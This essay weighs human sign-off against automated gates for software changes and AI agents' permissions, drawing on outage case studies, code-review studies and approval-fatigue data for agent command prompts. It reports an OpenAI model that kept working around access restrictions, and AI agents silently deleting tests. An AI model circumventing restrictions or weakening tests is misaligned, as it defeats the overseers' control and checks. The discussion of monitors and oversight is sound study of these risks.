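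Meta's figures cover only false alarms. KL and colleagues report that the false positive rate of the company's health checks fell from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. This rate seems to be the share of failed checks that were false alarms, because two senior engineers tested it by classifying 500 random failures. They found it was only slightly too low. KL and colleagues say the checks prevent a "significant number" of incidents a year, but don't say how many, or how many bad changes get through. A company can reduce false alarms by loosening its limits, which would also let more faults through. To help engineers avoid this, Meta lets them replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents.

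False alarms can also let bad changes through. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes how OANDA, a currency-trading company, lost a significant amount of money within seconds because of a bug that its automated tests had flagged. Staff had disregarded the failing tests because so many earlier failures had been false. Senior managers first wanted to add layers of approval and a separate testing team, but the engineers persuaded them to improve the automated tests instead and to make the results part of every deployment decision.

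Savor and colleagues also studied Facebook from 2008 to 2014, when the number of developers grew twentyfold. Critical failures stayed almost constant as deployments increased. On the trend line, every 10,000 extra deployments came with about four more critical failures a month, along with 13 of medium priority and 61 of low priority. But besides its gates, Facebook had a release engineering team, separate from the developers, that retested each update and could reject it. The team judged risk partly by the complexity of the update and the history of the developers involved. It was an outside check with access to the code and test results, so Facebook's record doesn't show that outside checks are unnecessary.

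Other gates predict which changes are risky before deployment. At Amazon's Prime Video, managers protect live sports broadcasts by freezing all deployments. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify the risky changes so that the rest could go ahead. They tested it on 149 past changes that had led to incidents and 2,831 that had not, using only changes held back from training. It caught about 117 of the 149 (78.8% recall), with about nine false alarms. On public code from the Apache projects, recall was higher, at 87.5%, but almost a third of the alarms were false.

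Kurup and colleagues intend the model to send changes to a human reviewer, not to block them. Its results come from past changes, so they don't show how many incidents it would prevent in live use. Code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed, so a short change isn't necessarily safe.

Meta has used a similar score as a gate that people can override. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a change whose score is too high can't go in during a code freeze. The developer can make the change less risky, wait for the freeze to end, or ask managers for an exception.

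Meta has since gone further and lets software approve low-risk changes with no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 331,000 changes have been merged this way. Changes the system reviewed were one-fiftieth as likely as other changes to cause a production incident and a third as likely to be reversed. Most of this gap could come from selection, because the system is designed to pick safe changes. For code written by people, for example, the default setting admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores. Sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers would show whether the reviewers add anything. Even without such a test, the figures show that software can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents.

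### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Three large outages in 2024 and 2025 happened when a change took a route without a canary release.

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and frequently receives data files that describe new patterns of attack. One type of file had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm at first because every early file had a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field. CrowdStrike released new files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). One of them had a real criterion in the 21st field, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

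Several gates let the fault through. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), all twelve automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. The validator, which checks each file before release, wrongly assumed that the software would supply 21 values. Several earlier releases had worked only because none of them used the 21st field.

Testing the new file on a real copy of the software would probably have prevented the outage, but CrowdStrike had done this only with an earlier file of the same type. CrowdStrike also didn't stage releases of this kind of content. A staged release would have limited the damage, since a crash is the easiest fault for a canary to detect. The file crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported by TechTarget in *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*.

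Rollback would have done little for machines that had already crashed, because many were stuck restarting. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows machines online with the software was more than 97% of its earlier level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the usual weekly variation. Those figures include machines that never crashed, so they don't show how many of the crashed ones had recovered. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases with a waiting period between stages, and customers can choose when to receive the files.

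Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors. Its outage on 18 November 2025 began with the gradual rollout of a change to database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The change let a query see more tables than before, so the query returned duplicate rows and doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. Cloudflare sent the file to its whole network at once, and the software that routes traffic failed because the file exceeded a size limit.

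The gradual rollout made the fault harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it reached an updated part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but Cloudflare took about three hours, until 14:30, to restore most traffic. The database change was released gradually, but the file also needed a gradual release, with a health check at each stage. The size limit could also have served as a gate if the software had rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one.

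The second outage came on 5 December. Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and noticed that an internal testing tool didn't support it. Staff turned the tool off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were affected for about 25 minutes. In a canary of 10,000 requests with the same mix of customers, about 2,800 would have failed instead of the usual handful.

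In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it now releases most configuration changes gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback. It said this would have avoided both outages, but also that a repeat of the November change could affect a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it, so "limited" might be more accurate than "avoided". Cloudflare's claim is plausible, since both faults caused errors at a rate that even a small canary would detect.

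A board would probably not have stopped any of the three incidents. Cloudflare produces a new bot file every five minutes, so a board could have reviewed only the original permission change, and to catch the problem its members would have had to know about an assumption in one query. Turning off an internal tool sounds harmless, and the staff who did it were following a standard procedure. But a board could have helped by asking beforehand which routes into production had no gradual release and who had agreed to that.

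### Gates compared with boards

None of these operators measured a board and a gate on the same kind of change. OANDA came closest, because it ran its trading software on its own servers and also supplied it to several large banks, whose policies did not allow continuous updates. Each release to the banks contained thousands of changes. When a release failed, the cause was much harder to find, and the developers had long since moved on to other work. Bugs that the banks considered minor but their clients found irritating went unfixed for months.

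This supports the argument that slow releases make faults harder to repair. But Savor and colleagues give no failure rates for either version, and they compare frequent with infrequent releases, regardless of who approved them. The banks' releases also got much more extensive testing, so they may have failed less often.

Li and colleagues report that before Microsoft introduced Gandalf, release managers relied on email, approval from several parties and their own experience. After Gandalf was introduced, the time to deploy across all of Azure fell by more than half. The paper doesn't compare outage rates before and after, so this rough comparison is further evidence about speed, not about failures.

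DORA's surveys cover far more organisations. Forsgren and colleagues found that teams with reliable automated tests had higher delivery performance, and the 2014 survey also linked proactive monitoring to high performance. These correlations suggest that the benefits of gates extend beyond companies as large as Microsoft and Meta. But they have the same weaknesses as the survey findings on boards, and they don't show how many bad changes a test or an alarm stops. Forsgren and colleagues also found that automated tests were linked to better performance when developers maintained them, but not when a separate quality team or a contractor did, possibly because developers who maintain their own tests are more likely to fix the ones that raise false alarms, as OANDA had to learn to do.

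## Do human reviewers catch errors when AI agents produce the work?

When AI writes most of the code, human reviewers look at and comment on a smaller share of the changes. That is a problem for DORA's alternative to change approval boards, which relies on a teammate to check every change. How many more errors get through is less clear, because most studies count reviews and approvals, not errors. The clearest count of errors comes from a narrower task, in which people reviewing an agent's commands one at a time stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands.

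### What DORA found about AI

In DORA's 2025 survey, people who used AI more reported higher throughput and higher instability, a measure that combines change failure rate with the share of deployments that are unplanned repairs. Nearly 5,000 people responded, and 90% of them used AI at work (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). In 2024, greater AI use was associated with lower throughput and, as in 2025, higher instability.

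The links with AI adoption are probably modest. DORA now expresses them in standard deviations, and its chart of ten outcomes runs only from −0.05 to 0.20. Harvey told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement". Suppose the link with instability is 0.1 and applies equally to change failure rate, and failure rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example of payment systems and websites. Someone whose AI adoption is one standard deviation higher would then report a failure rate 1.5 points higher.

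The adoption score combines three answers: how much people rely on AI, how much they trust the quality of its output, and how often they use it when they have a problem to solve. It doesn't measure how much code the AI wrote, and most respondents used AI through chat or predictive text, not as an agent. Trust is part of the score, so the score's link with instability could arise partly because people who trust AI check its work less.

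Harvey and DeBellis prefer another explanation, that a larger volume of changes causes instability where testing and other controls are weak. DORA admits that its survey can't show why throughput improved while instability didn't. It tested the popular argument that instability matters less when AI lets teams fix faults quickly, and found no evidence for it. Respondents may also misjudge how AI affects their own work. DORA cites an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% although they believed they had become 20% more efficient.

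DORA's guide *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts that productivity will fall temporarily after AI adoption, partly because of a "verification tax", the time developers spend reviewing generated code. It also warns that testing and change approval must scale to handle the extra volume. Google Cloud's post about the guide adds that these processes often become bottlenecks.

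The guide's figures on failures are assumptions in a sample calculation, as InfoQ (2026) points out. The yearly cost of failed changes is the number of deployments multiplied by the change failure rate, the hours needed to recover and the hourly cost of downtime. Before AI, the sample company deploys 50 times a year with a 5% failure rate, takes four hours to recover and loses $100,000 an hour, which comes to $1 million. With AI, it deploys 56 times with a 6% failure rate and loses $1.344 million. DORA's assumed increase in deployments accounts for $120,000 of the extra $344,000, and its assumed increase in the failure rate accounts for the other $224,000.

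DORA doesn't model the verification tax as a direct cost either. It expects heavier reviewing to reduce the number of deployments, but deployments rise in the sample calculation. A company whose reviewers can't keep up would need to enter less optimistic numbers.

People also often attribute software vendors' figures to DORA. The best-known example is that developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests while their organisations' delivery stayed flat. These figures come from Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which cites the company's own research as their source, published two months before DORA's report.

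CircleCI (2026), which sells software for building, testing and deploying code, analysed nearly 28 million automated workflow runs from September 2025. Average runs per day had risen 59% in a year, but the median team's had risen only 4%, while the top 5% of teams went from 6.8 to 13.4 runs per day. The extra load on automated checks therefore seems to fall mostly on a minority of teams. CircleCI says the successful teams are those that can validate code automatically at scale, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. More runs also don't necessarily mean more deployments, because rerunning a failed test raises the count too.

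In Thoughtworks' *The velocity trap* (2026), the host calls CircleCI's data "hard evidence" and contrasts it with DORA's findings on how teams feel they perform. Thoughtworks sponsored both the CircleCI and DORA reports. The reports measure different things, so CircleCI's data can't confirm DORA's findings about instability.

| Claim | Source | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher AI adoption goes with higher throughput and higher instability | DORA, 2025 | Survey answers |
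| Change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% | DORA, 2026 | Assumption in a sample calculation |
| Productivity falls by 15% for three months | DORA, 2026 | Assumption in a sample calculation |
| Developers merge 98% more pull requests, but delivery stays flat | Faros AI | Vendor's data |
| Workflow runs rise 59% on average and 4% for the median team | CircleCI | Vendor's data |

No annual DORA report for 2026 could be found as of early October. In July, DORA's website listed the return-on-investment guide as its latest report. The *2026 State of DevOps Report* has a similar name to DORA's older reports but comes from Perforce (2026), a software company. Perforce surveyed 820 people, more than half of them senior executives.

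### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to peer review. The study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit how much each developer could use them.

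By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and about 90% of those pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI had multiplied output by 1.46.

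The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on about 39% of pull requests before and 21% after, and approved roughly half without comment throughout.

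Since the total had tripled, the numbers changed more than the shares. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, these percentages imply roughly the following:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. A team that followed DORA's advice to have a teammate approve every change would have no unreviewed pull requests.

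All of this measures attention. To assess quality, He and colleagues looked at merge and revert rates. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they consider nearly flat, although the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. A merge rate can't show whether reviewers catch errors, because it only counts how often a person, or by the end sometimes software, approved the change.

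Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are a better measure of errors. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, but developers often repair a fault by writing a fix instead of undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. That check would miss fixes by colleagues and faults that took more than two weeks to appear.

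If comments from human reviewers had been preventing many serious faults, we would expect reverts to rise when the share of pull requests with comments almost halved. Human reviewers may never have caught many faults of the kind that lead to a revert, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead. The faults may also have got through and caused incidents, which the study didn't count. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and note that merge and revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. As with the surveys on boards, a steady failure rate doesn't show that the checking made no difference.

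Reviewers seem to have given AI-written work at least as much scrutiny as other work. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-written ones were as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. This fits DORA's idea of a verification tax. But a comparison within each month can't detect a decline in scrutiny that affects all work at once, which is the kind the company-wide figures show.

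He et al. consider the company unusually well suited to adopting AI, so other firms might see a smaller rise in output and less strain on their reviewers.

### Which changes go unreviewed

Studies across many projects also find less human review where AI does more of the work, but part of the difference comes from who is using the AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects at 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for the gap.

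The review rate was much lower for contributors the study calls fleet operators, whose work shows the strongest signs of automation. It fell below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout. The rate for fleet operators was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so agents can't explain all of the shortfall.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests produced jointly by a human and an AI were closed without an explicit review. More than two thirds of these pull requests came from people who didn't own the code they were changing, and projects approved them faster and with less scrutiny than similar work by core members. The pattern was reversed for purely human pull requests. Outsiders' code would seem to need more checking, although they may mostly have sent small, safe changes.

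Teams seem to save their attention for AI changes that look risky, as DORA advises, and leave others unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merge some work without review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type.

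Skipping human review of tests is questionable, however. A faulty test does not harm customers by itself, but it weakens the automated gate that every later change has to pass. Kim's foreword to DORA's 2025 report lists "silently deleted tests" among the problems he has seen with AI. If an agent deletes the web shop's test for orders of exactly £40 and nobody reviews the deletion, the error that test guards against can return with nothing to stop it. Segregation of duties therefore needs to cover the tests as well as the code they check.

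Studies using other measures have conflicting results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, whereas AI-written work took longer at He's company. The open-source figures compare different authors and tasks, and agents may get the easier jobs. The same study found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones. This indicates more human attention only if the count excludes bots, which wrote about half of all comments at He's company.

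Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a project merged the work, for both humans and agents. A good record is a sensible reason to trust someone's own code, but it may be a weak guide to code an agent wrote, since someone who has always written careful code might now be submitting code they have barely read.

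### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on an Amazon briefing note that would require junior and mid-level engineers to have a senior engineer sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied having any such requirement. Even if the report was accurate, a company adopting a rule isn't evidence that the rule catches errors.

A rule like this would take a lot of senior engineers' time at the volumes He and colleagues measured. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight others, and each of the eight opens 44 pull requests a month, 90% of them AI-assisted. The seniors would have to sign off on about 317 a month, or 158 each, which is seven or eight every working day. At fifteen minutes per pull request, each senior would spend about 40 hours a month on sign-offs, a full working week. They could keep up if they spent only two minutes on each,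 but the sign-offs would probably resemble the approvals without comment that became common at He's company.

The rule would also do little to direct attention to the riskiest changes. Once nine in ten changes are AI-assisted, it would cover nearly everything the team does, and senior engineers would spend as long on a corrected spelling as on a new payment page. Experience is still useful in a reviewer, since a senior engineer is more likely to know, for instance, that an old flag once switched on something dangerous. A team could make better use of that experience by requiring senior review only for changes that a risk score or a list of sensitive systems picks out. This would be peer review if the senior engineer belongs to the team, and external approval if not.

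### Approving an agent's commands one at a time

People also review agents while they work. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these prompts led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of the prompts according to Anthropic figures quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that change in August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier, software that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, decides on most actions instead of the user.

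Anthropic treats the 97% as a sign that approving had become a habit, while accepting that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. As with boards that approve over 90% of changes, the rate proves little alone. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 10 of the commands are dangerous. Two very different users could both approve 97%:

| | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
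|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless user | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

We can tell these users apart only if we know which commands were dangerous. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports the results of an Anthropic test in which this was known. Human testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Unlike the 97%, these rates measure errors caught, and they put the testers much closer to the careless user.

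The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from roughly 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't harder to recognise, at least for software. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline.

But fatigue can't explain why the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands when they were fresh. They may not have understood what the commands would do. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly, may also have contributed. To separate the two, an experimenter could show the same commands to two groups and tell only one that an agent had proposed them. If both groups missed the same number, the cause would be a general lack of knowledge or attention rather than excessive trust in the agent.

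Experience could make automation bias worse. DORA suggests that using AI builds trust in it and that trust leads to more use, so someone who has often seen an agent behave well may stop expecting trouble. He and colleagues cite earlier automation research which found that operators also drift towards over-reliance when they can't keep up with the system they supervise. In both cases, reviewers have mostly seen harmless actions, which is poor practice for spotting a rare dangerous one.

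Anthropic has an interest in the result of its test, because it made both the agent and the classifier, and fewer interruptions make the product more attractive. It also reports that customers on its business plans who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, though the most enthusiastic developers may have been the first to switch it on. Testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk, so real users might do better than 13.6%. The 89% excludes the harmless commands that the classifier blocked, which matters because most commands are harmless. If it wrongly blocked 1% of the 990 harmless commands in the example above, it would stop about ten of them along with nine dangerous ones.

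The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If people reviewed what it let through and caught those at the same 13.6% rate, they would stop about 16 more, raising the total from 89% to 90.5%. At the 5% rate of testers who had already answered 50 prompts, they would stop about six. People would add more if they were good at noticing the dangers the classifier misses, such as a command that is technically safe but deletes something the user still needs. In Claude Code, the user has to approve actions manually again if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session.

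Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks but only 3% of permission prompts, and infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. That may be true, since a plan comes up less often and describes the work in terms the user cares about. But users may also reject a plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show whether they catch dangerous plans. Finding that out would take a test like the one for commands, in which the experimenters know beforehand which plans are faulty.

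## Should a person sign off before an agent's permissions are widened?

A person should probably sign off when the new permission lets the agent do something nobody can undo, or work on a system where it has no track record. The person signing also needs to see test results and answer within a day or so. For smaller steps that are easy to reverse, a person can approve the limits once and let software apply them. Both answers are judgements from related evidence, because nobody seems to have compared organisations that require this sign-off with organisations that don't.

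### Approving an action, a code change or a permission

Suppose the web shop has an agent that handles parcel complaints. A member of staff might approve one action, such as an £18 refund. A developer might approve one code change the agent wrote, such as a fix to the refund page. A manager might widen the agent's permissions by letting it pay any refund up to £50 from now on without asking.

A mistake about the £18 refund costs £18. A faulty code change does harm until someone repairs it or rolls it back. Wrongly widening the agent's permissions authorises every refund it pays afterwards, including kinds the manager never thought of.

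The best evidence on human approval of single actions is Anthropic's test, in which people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. A manager who decides a few times a year whether to widen an agent's permissions wouldn't be fatigued like the testers, but might understand the request no better than the testers understood the commands.

There is much more evidence on code changes than on permission changes. DORA's surveys, the FCA's review and the banks' change tickets cover how long code changes wait and how often they cause incidents. A new permission may be one line in a settings file that is correct, loads without errors and passes every test, but the agent can still cause harm later by using it.

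In change management, the closest thing to widening an agent's permissions is ITIL's standard change, which also gives permission in advance. It would help to know how often organisations pre-authorise a type of change that turns out to be dangerous, but DORA's questions on approval don't cover this.

Widening permissions can also enlarge either an agent's action-space or its autonomy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates action-space, the range of actions an agent's tools and permissions make possible, from autonomy, how far the agent decides for itself how to act. Connecting the shop's agent to the payment system enlarges its action-space, even if a person still approves each refund. Removing that approval enlarges its autonomy.

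Connecting a new tool deserves as much scrutiny as dropping an approval prompt, even though only dropping the prompt lets the agent do more without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the role their user plays, points out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none. If the shop's staff click through refund prompts out of habit, the shop took on most of the risk when it connected the payment system.

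### The case against mandatory sign-off

Opponents of requiring sign-off can reuse most of the case against change approval boards. The approver is often far from the work and knows little about it. If a request says only that the agent needs write access to the orders database, a security manager can't tell whether the agent will just correct addresses or could also mark unpaid orders as paid. The team still has to wait for an answer, and there is fairly good evidence that outside approval causes delay. If the approver agrees to nearly everything, as the boards the FCA studied did, the delay may bring very little benefit.

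Delay could also make the requests themselves more dangerous. DORA argued that slow approval leads to larger releases, and the same incentive applies to permissions. If each request takes a month, a sensible team that needs a £50 refund limit now will ask for £500, plus the power to cancel orders and change addresses, in case it needs them later. The approver then has to accept or refuse the bundle. If something goes wrong, the shop may have to withdraw all three permissions while it works out which one caused the problem. No study has measured this for agents, so it remains an inference from how software teams behave.

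People can also bypass the approval process. An employee who is tired of waiting for approval can run the agent under their own login, which may already allow large refunds. The shop would then have an agent with wide permissions and no request on file, and the shop's records would attribute the agent's refunds to a person. Respondents to Puppet and CircleCI's survey said teams regularly bypassed heavy approval processes, and an approval form for agents is no harder to avoid than one for code.

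These objections are strong against a distant committee that reads summaries, but weaker against one well-informed person who answers the same day, since that person adds little delay and gives the team little reason to bundle changes. Opponents can reply that a sign-off rule rarely stays that light, because organizations add a second approver after the first bad incident.

### The case for it

Widenings are rare, so waiting for approval causes less delay overall. If each of the web shop's 800 deployments a year had to wait six days, the total delay would be 4,800 days. For four widenings a year, it would be 24 days. But a firm with 200 agents and four requests a year for each would have 800 requests to review, and its approvers would probably be as hurried as a board with 30 items on its agenda.

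Some actions also can't be rolled back. The shop can lower the agent's refund limit in a second, but it can't easily recover money the agent has already sent to a fraudster. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, and its examples of hard-to-reverse actions include entering a contract and emailing people outside the organisation. Automated gates work best when a quick rollback limits the harm, so a person's judgement beforehand adds the most when a permission covers actions that are hard to reverse.

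Someone must also be accountable for granting the permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's "allowed autonomy" by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it. At the third of the paper's five levels, people supervise the agent while it works and can interrupt it. At the fourth, they set the rules in advance, and at the fifth, the agent has delegated authority within those rules. As people supervise the work less, they exercise control mainly by deciding whether to grant the permission, so the paper calls for much stronger justification at the top two levels.

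Sign-off works as a check only if the signer can refuse and knows enough to do so. Knight Capital's chief executive had certified the firm's controls, but this didn't prevent its 2012 trading loss.

The team that asks for a permission is a poor judge of the request because it benefits from the approval. Someone in customer service who wants fewer refund emails will tend to focus on the agent's good record and overlook its odd cases. This is a reason to have a second person approve the request, as segregation of duties does for code, though that person could be a teammate.

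As I read the evidence, the strongest argument for sign-off is that an agent's good record under its old permissions is weak evidence of how it will behave under the new ones.

An agent that has drafted 5,000 refunds for staff to approve has shown that it drafts well when someone else decides, but it has never had the authority to issue one itself. Its test results may not help much in predicting how it would use that authority. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure whether an agent can do a task, not whether it will stay within its limits.

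### OpenAI's long-running model

A case at OpenAI shows how a record can mislead. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the company gave limited internal access to a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. The model did unwanted things that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, including working around restrictions on what it could reach. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met such a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

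OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and kept monitoring.

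Both sides can use this case. Defenders of sign-off can say that the good behaviour of earlier models did not reliably predict how a more persistent one would behave. They can add that approving actions one at a time cannot replace a decision about the permission, since OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence was not. Opponents can say that a person who relied on the original evaluations would have granted access too. A small rollout, monitoring, and the ability to withdraw access quickly contained the problem.

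The evidence for restoring access is weaker. The replay tested the safeguards on situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it shows less about how they would handle new ones. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but it did not say how many tasks that covered, so the result is hard to interpret.

### How much does a clean record prove?

If an agent fails each task independently with probability p, the probability that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

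After 300 tasks with no failures, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 1%. After 3,000 it is about 0.1%, so an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day could still fail once a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't rule out one that high. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take about 1.1 million tasks without a failure, or three years of work at that pace.

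Whether one failure a day matters depends on the permission. If the shop's agent wrongly refunds £18 once a day, the loss is about £6,600 a year, and staff might well cost more. Deleting a customer's account once a day would be unacceptable.

The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. Suppose one complaint in 1,000 comes from a fraudster who wants the refund sent to a different account. About three of 3,000 tasks would be like this. Even if the agent handled all three correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for such cases would be 63%, so the shop would know almost nothing about the cases that worry it most. A wider permission may also change the mix of tasks, since people who wouldn't bother to cheat for £20 might do so for £500.

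"No failures" also means only that nobody noticed any. If staff would notice only half of the agent's failures, it could still have a failure rate of about 0.2%, or two failures a day, after 3,000 apparently clean tasks.

None of this shows whether a person or software should decide, because either could apply the formula without checking what the 3,000 tasks were.

### When does sign-off pay for itself?

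Sign-off is worth the delay only if it prevents losses larger than the cost of waiting. To use invented figures, suppose a request waits six working days for sign-off, and each day of delay costs $1,000 in work the agent could have done, for a total of $6,000. Suppose also that 5% of requests are unsafe, and that granting an unsafe one costs $500,000 on average. If the approver stops a share s of the unsafe requests, sign-off saves an average of 0.05 × s × $500,000 = $25,000 × s per request. That exceeds $6,000 only if s is more than 24%.

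An approver who did as well as the people in Anthropic's test, at 13.6%, would save $3,400 per request and lose the firm $2,600 overall. One who stopped half of the unsafe requests would gain it $6,500. The break-even point moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Situation | Cost of delay | Unsafe requests | Cost of an unsafe grant | Share the approver must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
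| Starting case | $6,000 | 5% | $500,000 | 24% |
| Approver answers within a day | $1,000 | 5% | $500,000 | 4% |
| Monitoring limits the loss | $6,000 | 5% | $150,000 | 80% |
| Automatic tests remove most unsafe requests first | $6,000 | 1% | $500,000 | Sign-off never pays |
| The harm is large and nobody can undo it | $6,000 | 5% | $5 million | 2.4% |

In the fourth row, even an approver who stopped every unsafe request would save only $5,000 each time, less than the delay costs. In the last row, an approver who is usually wrong would still be worth having. A firm that applies one rule to both kinds of request will therefore waste money reviewing the first or take too much risk on the second.

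This calculation leaves out some effects. If the approver also refuses one safe request in ten, and each refusal costs $20,000 in lost benefit, the break-even share in the starting case rises from 24% to about 32%. But a team that knows someone will read its request may drop the unsafe parts before sending it, and a count of refusals would miss this. The most important number, the share of unsafe requests that approvers stop, is unknown.

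### Who decides in the published schemes?

Several organisations and researchers have proposed ways of deciding when an agent may do more. The most detailed is *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a cloud security industry body. It gives agents job titles that determine what they may do. An Intern may only read data and report. A Junior may recommend actions but carries them out only after a person approves. A Senior acts and then notifies people. A Principal acts on its own within an approved domain and passes unusual cases to a person.

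Before it can be promoted, an agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior. It needs more than 95% accuracy to become a Senior, measured by how often people accept its recommendations, and more than 99% to become a Principal. Every promotion also requires no critical incidents, a security assessment and evidence of business value. The technical owner and the business owner must sign off on every promotion. The security team must also approve promotions to Senior and Principal, and a risk committee must approve promotions to Principal.

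The scheme requires both evidence and signatures, which partly answers the complaint that approvers know too little. The signatures also add little delay compared with the fourteen weeks an agent needs to reach the top level, provided the approvers review the evidence as it comes in.

The acceptance rate is a weak measure, though, because an agent could pass the 95% threshold whether its user is careful or careless. The Cloud Security Alliance names approval fatigue as a main risk for Junior agents, and a tired approver accepts more recommendations, which makes promotion more likely. The criteria also set minimum times but no minimum number of tasks. An agent that made 20 recommendations in four weeks, all of them accepted, would qualify even though its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

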